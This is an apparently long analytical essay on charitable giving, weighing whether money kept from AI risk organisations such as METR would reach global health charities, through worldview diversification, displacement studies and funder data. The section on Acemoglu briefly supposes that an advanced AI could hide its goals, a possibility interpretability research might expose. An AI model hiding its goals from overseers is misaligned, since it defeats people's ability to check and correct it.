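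They present these 1% risks as matching the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing the danger. But LeCun's overall estimate is below 0.01%, and their illustration of it gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, only a 1% chance of taking over. Their price calculation assumes a takeover, so it leaves out most of his doubt. The price also depends on how far today's living standards are above the minimum needed to survive. The published figures fit a living standard about 47,000 times that minimum. At 50 times the minimum, the lowest price for removing the two risks would fall from 12% of consumption to about 5%.

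Growiec and Prettner calculate what a planner would pay for complete safety, which no charity can offer. Similarly, a patient with a fatal illness might give up most of her income for a certain cure, but that is no evidence that a particular clinic can cure her. Even if the planner's price is correct, to value a dollar given to METR a donor would also need to know how much of the danger that dollar removes, and the calculation doesn't estimate that.

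## The case that the two causes need not compete

Scott Alexander has argued that causes like AI risk and global health barely draw on each other's funds, so attacking one does little for the other, though critics and supporters of AI risk work mostly treat the two as rivals for the same money. Coefficient Giving accepts that they share its budget but funds both. It calls this approach worldview diversification, meaning that a large funder that finds several causes plausible should fund each of them.

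### When concern for one problem crowds out another

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should fear the harm AI already does, such as destroying jobs, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, that the article contained no argument against the future danger. He also thought the same research could help with both problems, since methods for finding out how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether an advanced AI was hiding its goals.

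Some readers defended Acemoglu by suggesting that the public can only worry about AI so much, so concern about superintelligence leaves less for unemployment. Alexander tested that idea on other problems in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. Nobody tells campaigners against police brutality to worry about faked police evidence instead. Economists would call those two concerns complements, because more of one raises demand for the other. Nor does anyone tell people who worry about obstruction in Congress to worry about COVID in poor countries instead. Those subjects compete for newspaper space, but only trivially, as vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour. Acemoglu's defenders are right only if present and future AI risks are substitutes, so that more concern about one reduces concern about the other. Alexander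 struggled to think of any other pair of worries that worked like that.

Alexander allowed that money might be different if a funder has set it aside for one subject. An agency with a disability budget, for example, cannot spend the same money on both research into cures and support for disabled people. But AI risk donors have no general budget for "AI". Alexander guessed that if they stopped funding AI risk, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks, would switch to nuclear war or pandemics, and Elon Musk would spend the money on another project of his own. Acemoglu would be more likely to get money from people who already fund work on unemployment.

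The reasoning applies partly to bed nets. A donor who cares most about extinction has other extinction risks to fund before malaria, which would make the redirected share small. But Alexander offered no data on what such donors do, and bed nets are a harder case for him than Acemoglu's causes because many AI risk donors belong to a movement that recommended global health charities to them first.

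Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that people make such arguments all the time. One gave the example of asking donors to help sick people in sub-Saharan Africa instead of sick people in America, because the money saves more lives there. Effective altruists have long raised money for global health this way, so it is hardly absurd to ask donors to move money from one cause to another.

Another reader thought that whether concerns compete for attention depends on the setting. When the US Senate debates one bill, it has less time for others, whereas philosophy students talking late at night can worry about as many things as they like. The general public is somewhere in between. Another objection was that campaigners get only two or three chances in a generation to convince the public that a danger that sounds like science fiction is real, so they should not waste one.

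One commenter suggested that limited attention matters only when a subject takes up a large share of it, and that long-term AI risk did not. AI in general now takes up much more attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reported that anxiety about AI had become a major issue in the American midterm campaign. But this reduces donations to the Against Malaria Foundation only if people who now read about AI would otherwise have read about malaria and donated.

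Fixed giving budgets are a more serious problem for Alexander's view. If a donor has pledged a tenth of their income and gives exactly that, each dollar they give to METR reduces what they give elsewhere. In *On giving to charity*, Salmon denied that people keep their total giving constant, saying that nobody he knew did so. Pledgers are an exception, and for other donors, experiments on displacement are better evidence than the habits of one writer's acquaintances.

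Coefficient Giving funds both bed nets and AI safety. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". He added that nearly every fund would have more to spend in 2026, so extra money for AI safety need not mean a cut for health, though it could still mean a smaller increase.

### A sliver of all charity

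A critic who wants more money for bed nets could also look for it in the rest of American charitable giving. Americans gave about $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). In the same year Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety research, up from $46 million in 2024. That is one funder and one kind of work, so the total for AI risk is higher, but even ten times $157 million would be about a quarter of 1% of American giving. MacKenzie Scott alone gave $6.65 billion, according to WTOP News' *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026).

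If the critic persuaded Americans to redirect 0.1% of their charitable giving to bed nets, the change would raise about $617 million, nearly four times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety. Much of that money would come from causes such as education and the arts in a rich country, where a dollar is unlikely to save a life.

The weakness of this argument is that most donors may be very hard to persuade. The writer Freddie deBoer complained that everyone who sincerely tries to do good shares effective altruism's goals. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that many alcoholics want to quit in principle, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous. Few donors compare charities before they give, and effective altruists who fund AI risk work are among those few. Many of them also read the same websites, so one essay can reach many of them.

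Funders can shift large sums in response to a calculation, as Coefficient Giving has done. In 2025 its staff and GiveWell's each assessed a sample of the other's grants. The two teams gave similar ratings to GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's staff rated Coefficient Giving's grants about three times as highly as GiveWell's staff rated them. Coefficient Giving gave both opinions equal weight and raised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from better health. Together these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) presents the comparison as the biggest single reason for the new commitment, though the funder also had more money to spend.

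However, Coefficient Giving was comparing GiveWell's grants with its own other work on health and wellbeing, and that comparison did not lead it to take the $175 million from AI safety. People who follow evidence also don't always end up favouring bed nets, as Karnofsky's change of mind about AI risk shows.

The critic should consider how much good each switch would do as well as how likely it is. In the earlier invented case, a dollar does 10 units of good in global health, 5 at an AI risk organisation and perhaps 1 at an ordinary charity. Moving $100 to global health gains 900 units if it comes from the ordinary charity and 500 if it comes from the AI organisation. To do as much good with the same effort, the critic would have to move 1.8 times as many dollars from AI risk donors. A critic who thinks AI risk work is worthless would put the gain from moving AI money at 1,000 units, close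 to the 900 from the ordinary charity, and should approach whichever donors are easier to persuade.

### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty. Coefficient Giving's own *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that now guide its grants. One prioritises measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for very poor people, and another prioritises preventing global catastrophes. The other two emphasise scientific progress and animal welfare.

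Diminishing returns are one reason to fund several worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, once a funder has paid for the best projects, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money and ten worldviews to fund. One share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the shares evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting all ten into the best worldview does only 2 × 5 = 10.

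Under the same assumptions, concentrating the money on the best worldview does more good than an even split once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns probably could not justify a split if one worldview were better by orders of magnitude. A donor who counts future generations as Bostrom does would see a gap at least that large, so diminishing returns alone would not be reason enough for that donor to buy bed nets.

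Coefficient Giving now relies more on the idea that worldviews may have no common scale. In 2018 Open Philanthropy used chickens to show how the choice of unit can decide a comparison even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human, and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the funder counts in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.1% of a human on average. Campaigns can spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar, so helping chickens probably does more good. If the funder counts in chicken lives instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then astronomical, so helping humans does more good.

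Some of the disagreement over whether to fund AI risk or global health is about values, because people differ on whether it is a loss if future people never exist. But much of it is about facts, such as how much a grant lowers the risk of catastrophe. These facts may be very hard to establish, but unlike the disagreement about values, they do not leave the two causes without a common unit of comparison.

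Karnofsky also argued from fairness. Before knowing who will be rich, people with different values might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest should also support the others' favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person's own cause would then achieve about half of what it could have, while the other causes would gain a great deal. In practice, a split also gives the funder staff who know several fields, which helps if its views change.

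The drawback is that the funder no longer compares every grant with every other. Open Philanthropy expected that scoring all grants in the same unit would put nearly all its money behind one worldview, so it planned to divide the money into buckets, each with its own standards. An AI safety grant would compete with other work on the long-term future, such as preventing pandemics, and a bed net grant with other help for people alive now. If a critic proved that one AI risk organisation was poor value, its grant might only go to another project in the same bucket. To get the money for bed nets, the critic would have to persuade the funder to resize the buckets.

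Open Philanthropy never meant to separate its buckets completely. It wanted to make exceptions for what it called outlier opportunities, where a modest sacrifice under one worldview would do an extraordinary amount of good under another. Berger's 2026 letter describes trying to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and sometimes between them. Under worldview diversification, AI risk and global health therefore still compete for Coefficient Giving's money, mainly when it sets their budgets.

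### Should donors give everything to the best cause?

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that donors who want to do as much good as possible should normally pick one charity. If the first $100 does the most good there, the second $100 almost certainly does too, because a small gift hardly changes how much the charity needs money. According to Econlib (2008), this holds unless the donor gives so much that the most important cause becomes the second most important. *Philanthropic diversification* notes a similar exception for gifts to very small charities. A new AI safety group with three staff might run out of good uses for a large donation long before the Against Malaria Foundation would.

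Being unsure which charity is best does not by itself justify splitting a donation. Investors spread their money partly because losing everything would ruin them. A donor is not ruined if a gift achieves nothing, so one who cares only about expected good should still give the whole amount to the charity that seems best. Coefficient Giving accepts this reasoning about risk and largely agrees with Landsburg about small donors. Karnofsky wrote that worldview diversification made no sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. A typical private donor to METR therefore cannot use worldview diversification as a reason to avoid choosing between the causes.

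Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to splitting even for a large funder. If each cause gets the same sum every year, the funder's choices can imply different exchange rates between the causes from one year to the next. Suppose that in the first year another $1 million for health would save 200 lives, while the last $1 million for AI safety averts one microdoom. In the second year, the last $1 million for health saves only 100 lives, while another $1 million for AI safety would avert three microdooms. The funder could move $1 million from AI safety to health in the first year and back in the second, saving 100 more lives and averting two more microdooms than under the fixed split.

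Flexible timing fixes this example without comparing the causes. A funder could spend $1 million of the second-year health money early and save $1 million of the AI safety money for the second year, with the same result. Open Philanthropy intended its buckets to be able to save money for later. Sempere acknowledges that more elaborate schemes can avoid the flaw but considers them hacks. He would rather funders estimated how much they value progress in each cause and then equalised the value of the last dollar spent on each, though he admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work.

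Coefficient Giving concedes that its approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard", and its staff disagree about how much the approach adds. In the announcement of the $175 million, Berger saw extra value in balancing riskier grants with GiveWell's safer ones, while his co-author thought the estimates of good done per dollar already captured the benefits. If those estimates can cover AI safety too, a fixed split is a crude substitute for comparing what the last dollar achieves in each cause. But if the worldviews have no common unit, "the best cause" has no single meaning, and a funder cannot follow the advice to give everything to it.

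## Whether money kept from one charity goes to another

The result of the redirection test depends partly on how much of a withheld donation the donor gives to other charities instead.

Economists have mostly studied the reverse question, whether raising more money for one charity causes others to receive less, an effect called displacement. If people had a fixed "altruism budget", every extra dollar for one charity would mean a dollar less for the rest, and a donor who dropped a gift would give the whole sum elsewhere. If people instead decided on each gift separately, neither a successful appeal nor a dropped gift would change what other charities received.

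### Giving after disasters

The most detailed records come from Britain, where the Charities Aid Foundation runs accounts for charitable giving. Account holders pay money in, cannot take it out, and tell the foundation which charities to send it to. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) followed about 100,000 account holders through six national appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for thirteen large aid charities after emergencies abroad. The records cover 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014.

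In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to the committee and its members were nearly five times their normal level. Over 20 weeks they were about 70% above normal, with no later dip. Donations to all other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks and then fell below normal. Over the whole 20 weeks they averaged 0.8% below normal, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

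The initial rise in giving to other charities came only from people who had given to the appeals. If more fundraising by those charities had caused the rise, people who had not given to the appeals would probably have given them more too. Scharf and colleagues concluded that the appeals had led donors to give to other charities sooner than they otherwise would have.

If the appeals had taken all their extra money from other charities, donations to those charities would have fallen by 4.5%. Scharf and colleagues could rule that out, but not the possibility that much of the money came from other charities. Their standard error gives a range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 2.5%. The best estimate is that other charities lost roughly 18 pence for each extra pound the appeals raised, but the loss could have been anywhere from nothing to 90 pence. The range is so wide because the aid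 charities normally receive only about 6% of the account holders' donations, so even a large transfer to them would barely change what other charities receive.

Donations to health charities were 5% lower over the 20 weeks. Taken alone, that result is unlikely to be chance, but Scharf and colleagues tested six categories of charity, and one of them might show a fall by luck. They also studied Britain's two largest annual telethons, after which donations to other charities rose slightly and did not fall back later.

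Fatal tornadoes in the United States offer a similar test, because nobody can predict where one will strike. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2021) used tax records to measure how people's giving changed after a tornado killed someone elsewhere in their state. There were 327 such tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. For each death, households more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2.2 million more to charity in total. The standard error in the manuscript is $1.1 million, so the true figure could be close to zero or above $4 million.

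That increase is in total giving to all charities, so people cannot have paid for tornado relief entirely by cutting other gifts. Charities near the donors' homes did not lose a significant amount, and an earlier version of the paper by Deryugina and Marx ruled out losses above 16% of the extra giving. But the data did not show whether these households gave less to charities in other states. The tax records also cover only people who itemise their deductions, who make up about 30% of households but give about 84% of the money individuals donate.

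Disasters may be a special case, because a tornado creates a new need and a donor can easily think of the response as an extra. In a national survey that Deryugina and Marx cite, nearly 80% of American households said that giving to disaster relief had not affected their other donations, though people may be reluctant to admit that it had. A yearly donation to METR or the Against Malaria Foundation is more like routine giving than an extra gift after a disaster.

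### Adverts and letters

Experiments with ordinary fundraising are closer to that kind of giving. For *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, Adena and Hager (2025) worked with Save the Children in Germany. For two weeks in November 2017, the charity showed fundraising videos on Facebook in a random selection of 7,686 postal codes and none in the rest. Adena and Hager tracked donations until the end of the year.

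Save the Children received about €18 more per day per million inhabitants in the areas that saw the videos than in the areas that did not, where the average was €129 (the standard error of the difference was nearly €10). An alliance of 23 charities doing similar work lost between €25 and €59 on the same measure, depending on the method of calculation, with standard errors of about €30. On a large German donation platform, projects for children lost about €41 relative to other projects during the campaign. Most of that gap had closed by the end of the year.

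Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the similar charities lost more than Save the Children gained, which could not have happened if donors had simply moved their money. Adena and Hager suggest that the campaign may have pushed other charities' adverts off Facebook, or that regular donors to other charities may have switched to Save the Children and given it less. The estimates are also so uncertain that the similar charities may have lost nothing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that similar charities compete for donations, but it is little help in estimating how much of Save the Children's gain came from them.

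Five large Dutch charities agreed to a similar test by post. In *Do charities get more when they ask more often?*, Donkers, van Diepen and Franses (2017) merged the charities' donor lists and chose people at random to receive about 17,000 extra letters, which the charities sent in the last week of March 2007. They found that an extra letter briefly reduced the response to other charities' letters. The lasting loss was to the charity that had sent it, whose own later letters raised less.

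In *Are charities in competition?*, a review of this research, the economist David Reinstein puts the gain to the sender at €1.81 per extra letter and the loss through competition at about 10% of revenue. The confidence interval for that loss is wide and includes zero. An earlier study by the same Dutch researchers, *Dynamic and Competitive Effects of Direct Mailings* (2009), found that letters from rival charities tended to raise total giving briefly.

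The Dutch experiment left out people who gave by automatic transfer or were members of one of the charities, because the charities did not want to bother these valuable supporters with more post. People who have pledged a tenth of their income are more like these excluded donors than like people who give when a letter arrives, so the result may not apply to pledgers.

Two charities can do almost the same work without taking each other's donations. Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Charity Competition under Spatial Differentiation*, asked about 350 people in two neighbouring German cities to donate some of the €15 they had earned for answering a survey. They could give to either city's food bank, or to both. When the researchers offered to match donations to one food bank, people gave it more of their own money. The other food bank did not lose a significant amount, and in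 some cases it gained. With only about 350 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

### Choices in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments find more displacement. Reinstein (2007), in *Substitution Between (and Motivations for) Charitable Contributions*, had participants make a series of real donations while he varied the cost of giving and the choice of charities. When a change led people to give one charity a dollar more, they gave the others 37 cents less in total. Among people who kept giving to both charities, the reduction was 80 cents. The effect was stronger between charities with similar purposes, such as UNICEF and CARE.

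Reinstein's review reports that people in his laboratory work redirected roughly 50% of the money between charities on average. Some behaved as if they had a fixed budget for charity, while others never moved money between causes. The average could therefore come from a group in which half the people redirect everything and half redirect nothing. Whether money kept from AI risk organisations would go to other charities depends heavily on which kind of person gives to them.

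Filiz-Ozbay and Uler (2018) asked whether competition between charities brings in new money or only moves it around. They gave participants a rebate on donations to one of two charities. According to Reinstein's review, the other charity almost always lost some money. Where the two were close substitutes, a 10% cut in the cost of giving to one lowered donations to the other by about 3.5%. But the rebates also raised total donations, as Gallier and colleagues note, so only part of the gain for the charity with the rebate came from the other charity.

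Cairns and Slonim found something similar outside the laboratory, in a study that Reinstein's review describes. Churchgoers at Mass knew that a second collection would follow the first. The second raised $7,695, and the first raised $1,708 less than it otherwise would have. That loss was 22% of what the second collection raised, even though the same people were giving on the same morning.

### Do larger donors have a budget?

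Donors who give a lot seem more likely to move money between causes. Reinstein (2011), in *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?*, used a survey that questioned the same American households repeatedly between 2001 and 2007. Households that gave more to one kind of charity also tended to give more to others, as one would expect of generous people, so Reinstein compared each household with its own usual giving. When a household gave more than usual to one cause, it often gave less than usual to another, and this was most common among larger donors.

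Reinstein suggests that small donors mostly respond to whichever appeal reaches them, while larger donors weigh their causes against each other. If so, critics should expect people who give a tenth of their income to redirect a larger share of any money they withhold from one charity than the general public would. The evidence is not very firm, because people had to remember what they had given and may have categorised the same donation differently in different years. Reinstein also had to assume that, apart from substitution, whatever changes a household's giving to one cause tends to change its giving to others in the same direction.

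The British account holders are large donors too. The median holder gives £450 a year, and just over half would rank in the top tenth of British donors. Yet the disaster appeals caused little measurable drop in their giving to other charities. This weakens the idea that large donors always give a fixed total, although the margin of error is wide enough that many of them may do so.

Their accounts also show why it matters how a donor has committed money. Once money is in an account, the holder can only give it away, so a person who gives up on one charity must eventually send the money to another, but can pay in less next year. The same is true of a donor-advised fund. If critics persuade someone with such a fund to give up on a charity, the money already in the fund will still go to some charity, though not necessarily a health charity.

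### Why the results differ

In *The Altruism Budget*, Gee and Meer (2019) reviewed research on whether giving to one charity comes at the expense of others and called the evidence "decidedly mixed". They found that a gift today does not generally seem to reduce what people give later, but its effect on giving to other charities at the same time was harder to summarise.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers present the choice. Laboratory participants divide money between two charities within minutes, while someone who gives to a disaster appeal may not think about cancer research until a letter arrives months later. Reinstein's review concludes that giving to one charity tends to displace giving to another when the requests come close together and the charities are easy to compare. It finds more mixed results when weeks separate the requests. Reinstein and his colleagues varied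 the delay between two requests and found some displacement, but no clear sign that a longer delay reduced it.

Some experimental designs guarantee displacement. Reinstein mentions an experiment on matched donations in which people fixed their total donation before choosing the charities, so giving more to one meant giving less to another.

Field studies, by contrast, can easily miss displacement. If an appeal takes $1 million from 10,000 other charities, each loses $100 on average, which is too little for any of them to notice. Researchers can add up donations to all the charities, but the total may fall by too small a percentage to detect reliably. This problem limited the British study, where full displacement would have lowered other donations by only 4.5%.

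Appeals also affect both how much people give and how they divide it. If D is the total a person gives and s is the share that goes to the charity making the appeal, the other charities receive

**D × (1 − s)**

Suppose a donor gives $100 a year, $10 of it to disaster relief. After an appeal, she gives $112.50, of which a fifth, or $22.50, goes to disaster relief. Her priorities have shifted towards disaster relief, but the other charities still receive $90 because her total giving has also increased.

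Scharf and colleagues built a model to separate these effects. It treats donors as buying "warm glow", the good feeling that comes from giving, and an appeal as lowering the price of that feeling at one charity. In the simplest version, other charities lose money only if

**σ > |γ|**

Here σ measures how readily donors accept one source of warm glow in place of another, and |γ| measures how strongly they respond when warm glow in general becomes cheaper. Scharf and colleagues extended the model over time and found that other charities could gain at first and lose later, as they had observed, only if σ was greater than 1. That means donors treated giving to disaster relief and giving to other charities as substitutes, but the appeals raised total giving enough to hide this substitution.

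This helps reconcile the field studies with the laboratory results. People may be willing to swap one good cause for another, as Reinstein's participants were, and still give more in total when something moves them. But a critic who talks people out of a donation gives them no reason to increase their total.

### From appeals to criticism

Nearly all of these studies measure how giving to other charities changes when an appeal, a rebate or a matching offer raises giving to one charity. The critics of AI risk organisations want to reduce giving to those organisations, and a reduction may not affect other charities by the same amount as an increase.

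Suppose a donor gives $10 to an AI risk organisation and $90 to other charities, and criticism persuades her to cut the organisation's share of her giving from 10% to 5%. If she still gives $100, the other charities receive $95, including all $5 she withheld from the organisation. If her total falls to $95, they receive $90.25. The organisation has then lost $5.25 and the other charities have gained 25 cents, so only about 5% of the money it lost has gone to them.

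In the model that Scharf and colleagues use, small rises and small falls have equal and opposite effects. If criticism makes a gift less satisfying, the donor gives less in total, and other charities gain only if she is more willing to switch causes than to give less. If their best estimate of 18 pence in the pound also held in reverse, donors would give 18 pence more to all other charities combined for each pound that criticism kept from one charity.

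Reinstein stated his laboratory estimate for decreases as well as increases, so when people gave one charity a dollar less, they gave the others 37 cents more. In the hypothetical case explaining the redirection test, the critic does good only if at least half of the withheld money reaches global health. At 37 cents in the dollar, the critic would fail even if all the money that moved went to bed nets. At the 80 cents Reinstein found among people who kept giving to both charities, the critic would succeed if at least five-eighths of the money that moved went to bed nets.

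Donors may respond differently to criticism of a charity than to an appeal. Someone who has set aside $1,000 to give this year and then loses faith in the recipient still has that money to give, so more of it may reach other charities than the studies of appeals suggest. But a donor who learns that a trusted charity wasted her money may become warier of charities in general and keep the next $1,000. Many critics also recommend a charity they consider better, which makes their criticism partly an appeal for bed nets. That appeal might raise money for bed nets even from readers who had never planned to give to an AI risk organisation. Any such gain would be a reason to recommend bed nets, which a critic can do without criticising another charity.

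### Scandals and poor ratings

Bad publicity about a charity is the closest thing to a natural test of what happens when donors are discouraged from giving to it. It could help similar charities if donors switch to them, or hurt them if donors start to distrust the whole field. In *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, Xu (2022) used software to detect when media coverage of individual charities turned sharply worse, and found that donations to charities with similar missions rose afterwards.

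Xu identified similar charities by comparing the wording of their mission statements. When he grouped charities by conventional sectors instead, he did not find the effect. Donors apparently wanted a close match to the work they had been supporting. For METR, the closest matches are other AI safety groups, while the Against Malaria Foundation has a very different mission. Discrediting a single AI risk organisation may therefore mostly help similar organisations. Criticism of the whole field might have a different effect, because it would make those organisations less attractive too. A rise in donations to similar charities shows only that some money moved, since donors may have kept the rest of what the criticised charity lost.

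The sexual abuse scandals in the American Catholic Church are a much larger example. According to *Substitution and Stigma*, the Church lost about two million members, while participation in other faiths and the number of people with no religious affiliation both rose. A rough calculation suggests that non-Catholic faiths gained more than $3 billion in donations. People often moved to churches very unlike the one they had left. Baptist churches gained significantly, for instance, but the Episcopal Church did not. This is evidence against the idea that donors always look for the closest match.

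Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) reached a gloomier result about the same scandals, using more than 3,000 scandal events across the United States between 1980 and 2010. Average charitable giving in an affected zip code settled about 4% lower, which would mean a drop of roughly 12% among its Catholics. Catholic charities lost donations, but charities linked to other denominations did not gain any. People who left the Church because of a scandal did not join another church.

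These two findings conflict. If the $3 billion estimate is right, much of the money went to other religious organisations, whereas the zip code results suggest that most of it left charity altogether. The zip code results are more convincing than a rough national calculation because they compare the same places before and after a scandal. They also show that the loss can last for years, so a critic should not assume that disappointed donors will soon choose another charity.

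Both findings concern an institution that many people had belonged to since childhood and that had betrayed them. A donor who learned that METR is worse value than bed nets would be much less disappointed and would have less reason to turn away from charity as a whole, so less giving would probably disappear than the Catholic case suggests.

Ratings are closer to what the critics offer, because donors learn from them how good a charity is without anyone being accused of a crime. Charity Navigator, an American website, awards charities up to four stars. *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021) found that a rise from three stars to four increased a charity's donations by 6% in the following period, and by 11% at smaller charities. The average charity in that group received $11 million in donations, so a 6% increase would be $660,000. A charity that slipped back to three stars would presumably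 lose a similar amount. Donors evidently pay attention to ratings, but a change in one charity's income does not show whether the money came from other charities or from the donors' own spending.

In a laboratory experiment that Gallier and colleagues describe, people choosing among ten charities gave more to those that turned out to have better ratings. They had the alternatives in front of them and expected to choose. A donor who happens to read an essay against AI risk organisations has no such list and hasn't set out to pick a charity, so they may do nothing.

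None of these studies took existing supporters of a charity, showed a random half of them evidence that it achieved little, and then tracked all their giving. The British accounts would suit such an experiment because their holders make nearly all their donations through them. Researchers would need to record which charities received the money and follow donors for at least several months, because the first five weeks can be misleading, as they were after the disaster appeals.

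## Where the money of AI risk donors would otherwise go

Those studies mostly concern ordinary donors, but a few very rich people supply most of the money for AI risk organisations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders. Its amounts are often best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | AI safety, 2025 | AI safety, 2026 (expected) | Other causes |
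|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Global health, farm animals, pandemics, economic growth |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Life sciences, AI's economic effects, communities |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Animal welfare, democracy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Other threats to human survival |
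| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic science |

Including the smaller funders on the list, the total is about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the total in both years and is also a major funder of global health.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists slightly lower totals than the table: $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for AI safety, AI security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

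It gave just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI. In 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), it gave $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommends, about half what it gave to AI. It also made other health grants. For 2026 it first expected to give a little over 10% of its funding to GiveWell's recommendations, as GiveWell reported, but it has since raised that commitment to $1 billion.

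Both causes have therefore grown. This was possible because Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of the money, are spending faster. They want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can. In late 2025 Forbes India put Moskovitz's wealth at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures, their foundation, at about $10 billion. Money they withhold from AI risk will probably reach some charity eventually, even if it stays invested for a few years first.

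Where donors would send their money instead depends on what a critic persuades them of. If Coefficient Giving's staff decided that METR was poor value, the money would probably go to another AI safety group, and very little would reach bed nets. The staff already turn down many AI proposals, including good ones, and say that a shortage of staff time is their main constraint.

If the couple stopped funding AI risk work altogether, global health could gain a lot, since it has received the largest share of their giving so far. Farm animals, pandemic prevention and economic growth could also receive some of the money. But the funder has been growing more concerned about AI risk. Alexander Berger, who used to run its health and wellbeing grants, wrote in his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving that he at first doubted whether AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Several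 years of rapid progress in AI have made him take the danger more seriously.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded AI risk work for longer than almost anyone. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million of grants in 2024, the last year of a five-year pledge. He had promised at least $42 million for that year, which was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. He has kept giving since, but when a reader asked whether he had a plan for the rest of his money, he said he had none.

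Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he was the only funder of its $34 million round in 2025. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $548,000 for METR. Most of the other recipients also work on AI. The exceptions include SecureDNA, a biosecurity project that received $1.5 million, and a small group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. None of the recipients is a health charity of the kind GiveWell recommends.

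The fund's method makes it likely that money withheld from one AI group would go to another. Evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If evaluators lower their estimate for one applicant, the others look better by comparison. One evaluator, the blogger thezvi (2025), wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 many good ones were outgrowing what the fund could support.

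Tallinn could also give less in total, since the 2025 round went well above the $10–20 million that the fund had planned. Either way, criticism would probably redirect almost none of his money to global health.

Some of Tallinn's grants also depend on what other people give. About $9.7 million of the 2025 round was in matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Of METR's $548,000, $428,000 was in matching pledges. If a critic had persuaded a small donor not to give to METR before it had claimed the whole match, METR could therefore have lost some of Tallinn's money too. Tallinn could then have spent that money on something else, most likely another AI group.

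### Small donors

Critics who publish essays mostly reach small donors, many of whom belong to the effective altruism movement. Of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes in the movement's 2024 survey, about 70% called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*). In the first survey, in 2015, global health had a clear lead.

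The people most involved in the movement favour work on AI risk more than less involved people do. On average, they would give 39% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, which include AI risk, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less involved respondents would give 30% to long-term causes and 46% to near-term help.

Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that 26% of respondents in 2022 gave their top rating to both long-term and near-term causes. About 38% gave it only to a long-term cause and 21% only to a near-term one.

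Many have also changed their minds, mostly in the direction the critics object to. According to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents in 2019 had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty, and 54% had moved to the long-term future or extinction risk. So about a quarter of all respondents had once put global poverty first but no longer did. They know the bed net charities well and could easily return to them, but they have already heard the case for bed nets and found it less convincing than the alternative.

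Donations have favoured global health more than opinions have. For 2019, Rethink Priorities' *Donations* shows that 62% of the people who named a cause had given to global poverty charities, and 18% to charities working on AI or the long-term future. The poverty charities received $1.7 million, and the AI and long-term future charities $418,000. Only a fifth of respondents said where their money went, and the percentages don't show how many of the 18% also gave to poverty charities.

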